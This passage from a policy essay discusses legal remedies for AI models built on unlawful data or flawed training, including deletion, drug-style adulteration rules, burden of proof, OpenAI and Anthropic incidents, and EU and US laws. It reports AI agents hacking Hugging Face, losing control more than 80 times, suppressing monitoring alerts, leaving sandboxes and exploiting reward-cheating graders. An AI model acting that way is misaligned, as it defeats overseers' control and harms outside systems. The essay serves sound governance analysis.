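Wilf-Townsend would have a judge begin with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of the value did, deletion is usually fair. If little of it did, the judge should consider how blameworthy the developer was, what harm the model would go on causing, and whether a filter, more training or a compulsory licence fee would be enough. He compares this to the law on buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let the building stand, and make its owner pay, if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive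 and the builder didn't know the building crossed the boundary.

Kaminski objects that this brings back the problem of valuation, which deletion helped avoid. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate is often enough. Nobody needs an exact figure to see that one novel contributes little to GPT-4, or that Cambridge Analytica's algorithms depended heavily on Facebook data. He accepts that other cases are harder, such as when a general model becomes commercially useful only after a company fine-tunes it on a small unlawful dataset.

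The amount of data is an especially poor guide to the effect of a safety breach. In the trading-voyage experiment by Baines and colleagues, altering 164 of 8,192 examples was enough to reverse how a model usually settled conflicts. If the breach was a skipped review, the developer gained time, and there may be no unlawful data to value. A regulator could try to estimate when the developer would have released the model if it had followed the rules, and take the profit it made before that date.

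### What deletion would cost, and who would pay

Deletion can also take too little from a developer, because AI models go out of date quickly. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol less than six months after its public release. If a regulator took two years to prove a breach, it might order the destruction of a model that nobody used any more. The developer would still have the customers and revenue the model had brought in, and perhaps a successor trained on its answers. It isn't clear whether an order covering models developed "in whole or in part" with certain data would apply to a successor trained on the old model's answers but not on the data itself.

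Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *AI Model Disgorgement*, warn that a retrained model may behave differently enough to disrupt other systems that depend on it. Customers already face this disruption whenever a developer retires a model, so harm to users is a weaker argument against deletion. A regulator could give customers the same kind of notice they get when a model is retired, with longer for hospitals or researchers who need time to check a replacement.

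A harder problem is that destroying the model may hurt the wrong people. Kaminski reports Lee's point that several companies often contribute to one AI system. If a data supplier broke the law, destroying the model might barely affect the supplier but ruin a small business that had built its product on the model in good faith. This is a reason to fine the supplier, but a weaker reason to let a developer that knew about the breach keep the model, because any business could then protect its gains by acquiring innocent customers.

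Achille and colleagues, who worked for Amazon's cloud-computing business, also argue that developers can't retrain a very large model from scratch every time someone objects to part of the data. They suggest dividing the data into separate portions in advance, training a small model on each and combining the results. To remove some data, the developer drops or retrains only the small models that used it. In one set of image-classification tests, removal took as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, though the combined model made more errors. The method also fails if the unwanted data is spread across every portion.

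These results show that the cost of deletion depends partly on the developer's earlier choices, though they don't show that a developer could build a leading language model this way. A developer that kept no record of where its data came from, or saved no checkpoints, has a weaker case for leniency when it says that any alternative to keeping the model would be too expensive.

Sometimes deletion is no longer possible. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could download. A court could order Meta to delete its own copy, but the order would not normally bind the many other people who have one. If deletion were the only penalty, a developer could escape most of it by publishing the weights, so a regulator needs to be able to take money instead.

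Deletion also destroys a model that may be useful. A private claimant who wins a deletion order can agree to waive the order for payment, and the model survives. Wilf-Townsend notes that a public agency may think it improper to sell permission to benefit from a crime or deception. For a well-behaved model, making the developer pay more than it gained from the breach will usually be the better remedy, if someone can estimate the gain and the developer can pay. Deletion makes more sense when the developer broke the rule deliberately, most of the model's value came from the breach, and fines have already failed to change the developer's conduct.

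### Rules that exist because tests miss things

American drug law is stricter about how a product was made. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if every tablet the maker tested was perfect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, acknowledges that there may be nothing wrong with such a drug.

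Tests can't find every defect. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that tests only 100 tablets from a batch of two million because testing destroys them. If all 100 pass, the 3/n rule puts the share of defective tablets below about 3%, which could still mean almost 60,000 bad tablets. Clean equipment and careful records protect patients from defects that the sample missed.

This argument differs from deterrence. A drug company that broke the rules by accident, and gained nothing, still has an adulterated product. Wilf-Townsend's question about how much of the value came from the breach would be irrelevant here, because the rule exists to give people confidence in the product. A breach can likewise be strongly linked to a model even when it added nothing to the model's abilities. A review of training environments is meant to catch faults that later tests might miss, so a developer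 that skipped it has less reason to trust the tests.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A developer can run far more tests than a drug company can, because testing a model doesn't use it up and every copy has the same weights, but the developer still can't test every situation in which people will use the model. More importantly, drug makers have had decades to learn which manufacturing conditions matter, while AI developers are still learning which training practices do. A law that treated every departure from today's practices as adulteration would condemn some models because their developers broke rules that turn out to be useless.

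The drug rule has exceptions for products that are hard to replace. During a shortage, the FDA sometimes lets patients keep receiving a medicine from a factory that broke the rules, often with extra checks. Few AI models are as hard to replace as a cancer drug, so a developer could rarely argue for the same exception.

A developer can also sometimes carry out a skipped check after training. If it added 100 environments without review, it can review them later and find out whether any rewarded cheating. A drug company can't go back and inspect a dirty room as it was on the day it made the tablets. The late review is possible only if the developer kept the environments and the training records. If it deleted them, the missing review remains a reason to doubt the model, however well the model behaves in tests.

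## Who decides that a model is cleared, and who must prove it?

A developer that skipped a review would usually also carry out the late one and decide whether the result was good enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case from that year, in which the company chose the remedy and judged that it had worked. A model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

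### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary. These staff are allowed to end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

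Under this rule, doubt is a reason not to continue. On June 27, responders let the cybersecurity test continue. The rule would have changed that decision only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

OpenAI has published less about restarting. In August it promised a protocol that would set out who can pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their return, but it did not name the people or roles that would have this authority. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security, and it can halt a model's release under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

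By September, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that can block a model like GPT-6 Astra from internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The check matters because some risky models, including Internal Model 1, never reach customers. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in by itself, because that happened while OpenAI was testing the model. The overview does not specify a pass mark or who could grant an exception.

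OpenAI's thresholds for containing or correcting a model during training are similarly vague, since the company has described three levels of response but given no figures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework while its largest planned RL run was on hold. Outsiders therefore had little to compare the August 28 restart with.

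A developer has some reason to keep its exact limits private. A model might learn them from published text, and a company with little experience of such limits may need to change them. But a developer can also quietly relax a private limit when a launch is near. Giving the limits to an outside reviewer before training starts would reduce both the risk that a model learns them and the risk that the developer relaxes them unnoticed.

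### Outside reviewers

Outsiders have examined several of these companies' safety claims, mostly by invitation. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to assess how its models behaved during the Hugging Face incident. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what the agents had done on the two companies' networks. METR and Redwood published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic later announced that METR would review its incidents too, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

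UK AISI has tested models from both companies, and Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days. None of these reviewers could forbid a developer from using a model. They could embarrass the developer by publishing their findings, but the developer decided what to do about them.

The value of a review also depends on what the reviewers see. Redwood's reviewer of the grading error found OpenAI's evidence unconvincing if he assumed that the company had reported selectively. On a stricter view, outsiders should have enough information to be convinced without trusting the company. A developer would have to let reviewers choose their own sample of training records, run their own tests on the flawed and repaired models, and publish without its approval. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wants something similar for pauses in training, and told *Fortune* that the industry needs "predictable,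 verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Developers can object that the records contain trade secrets or customers' data, and that wider access to the weights makes theft more likely. Reviewers could avoid much of this risk by working inside the developer's systems and taking away only their conclusions. It is harder to fix their dependence on the developer for access. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, unless a law guarantees access.

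Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government in a letter to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

### What European and American laws cover

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

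The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as those to public health and safety, including risks that come from development. A grader that taught a model to attack computer systems could therefore matter under the Act before the model harmed anyone. The Act does not forbid flawed training as such, so a harmless breach of a company's own rules probably would not matter. The Act may not apply to Internal Model 1 at all, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

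The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. It lets a developer skip parts of the assessment, including outside evaluation, for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on simple benchmarks relevant to the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different danger from it or know of a difference between the two models that is likely to increase the risk.

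A developer that knew about a serious flaw in the new model's training would struggle to meet the last condition. But if the developer had missed the flaw, the model might still pass, since a simple benchmark may not reveal a disposition to cheat. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out the full assessment.

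California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises the risk of catastrophe by doing so.

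SB 53 applies to a training flaw mainly after the flaw has affected what a model does. A developer could still break the law by skipping a review it had promised in its published framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no one the power to withdraw a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it largely follows SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which could have applied to a model with a dangerous flaw from training before any incident occurred.

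None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before it uses a repaired model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to stop the use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

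Lutnick's letter did not give details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown cites public reports that another US company had warned the government about the method because it gave people access to hacking abilities the safeguards were meant to block. The reported fault was in the safeguards, not in the model's training, but someone still had to decide when a repair was good enough.

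The Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls this a new use of those powers, because the department had previously treated remote use of software as outside export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Four days later the government relaxed the controls further (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Decoder reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

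Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the requests that had caused concern, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, these tests do not explain why the government stopped the models or why it let them return. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

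The Commerce Department decided that Anthropic had done enough, but outsiders could not check its reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its original order. The head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

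Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critical commentary, accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but calls this system arbitrary. Its author suspects that officials used the order against a company they had already quarrelled with over military use of its models. Secrecy makes this suspicion hard to rule out. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for advanced models in early August and declined to publish that too.

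### California's case against OpenAI

In a lawsuit, the government at least has to state its accusations in public. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own policies and misled the public. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

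No court has ruled on the allegations. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to reports it had published and safeguards it had strengthened.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking $2,500 for each proven violation of the state's unfair-competition law, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or about $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face. Neither news report mentions a request to delete a model.

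The suit concerns how OpenAI treated the public, so it covers training flaws only where they contributed to danger or deception. If Bonta wins, a judge could supervise how OpenAI tests its models, much as judges once supervised school boards. But a lawsuit is a slow way to decide whether one model is fit for use. Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol about five weeks after he filed.

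### Who should have to prove what?

Bonta has to prove his case, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence. He complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. This imbalance is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which has the checkpoints, the training records and the staff who understand them. The developer also created the uncertainty, as Justice Stevens said of the police in *Nix*. Drug companies in the United States bear a similar burden, since they must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

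Nobody can prove that a model has no faults, so a regulator that wanted certainty could block every repaired model. Officials might also be too cautious, because people would blame them for a disaster but not for a useful model that never appeared. Small developers might not be able to afford the tests.

If the regulator had the burden of proof instead, developers would have more protection against orders like the one Anthropic received. An official who had to identify the fault and defend the evidence before a judge would find it harder to act for unrelated reasons. European law puts some of this burden on the regulator, since the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it asks a company to reduce a systemic risk. However, it can ask for a recall whenever that is necessary and appropriate.

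A regulator may be unable to prove that a model has a hidden fault even when it does, just as the auditor in *AuditBench* often missed planted faults. Meanwhile, people would keep using the model.

The burden of proof could instead depend on how serious the flaw is. If a model only mentioned goblins too often, a regulator would need evidence of harm before it could interfere. If there were credible evidence that a model attacked other computers, its use would have to stop until the developer showed that a repair had worked. The Supreme Court shifted the burden to Alabama in a similar way in *Hunter v. Underwood*, once the challengers had shown that race motivated the voting ban. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does the same on a small scale, because it requires staff who receive a severe alert to show that nothing is wrong.

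This approach requires someone to judge how serious a flaw is, often before anyone understands it, and a developer has an incentive to call its own flaws minor. Even an honest developer can get this wrong, as OpenAI did in early July when it treated its agents' activity as a security fault. It would be safer to shift the burden of proof when staff see a model do certain things, such as leave its sandbox or use credentials it wasn't given. Staff can check whether these things happened without first working out why the model did them.

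### Will developers still report flaws?

If finding a serious flaw shifts the burden of proof to the developer, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Fines and deletion orders have the same effect. California's suit makes this worry more concrete because Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's announcement that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research on how models become harder to supervise. The figure of more than 80 losses of control also came from OpenAI. After reading the complaint, a lawyer at another AI company might advise researchers to write less down.

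Silence also has risks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information as well as running unsafe tests, and saying less would not have protected it from the first accusation. Victims may also disclose an incident first. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. But silence is less risky when a flaw harms nobody outside the company. Outsiders would probably never have learned that graders had read some models' reasoning if the developers had not told them.

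Regulators can make reporting safer without ignoring the flaw. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks an aviation rule and reports it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. SB 53 makes reporting somewhat safer by exempting incident reports from public-records requests and protecting certain employees who report serious dangers.

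A similar rule for AI could reduce the fine for a developer that promptly reports an honest mistake, but still require the developer to show that the repair worked. Developers would have less to fear from reporting, and users would not have to accept weaker evidence that the model is safe.
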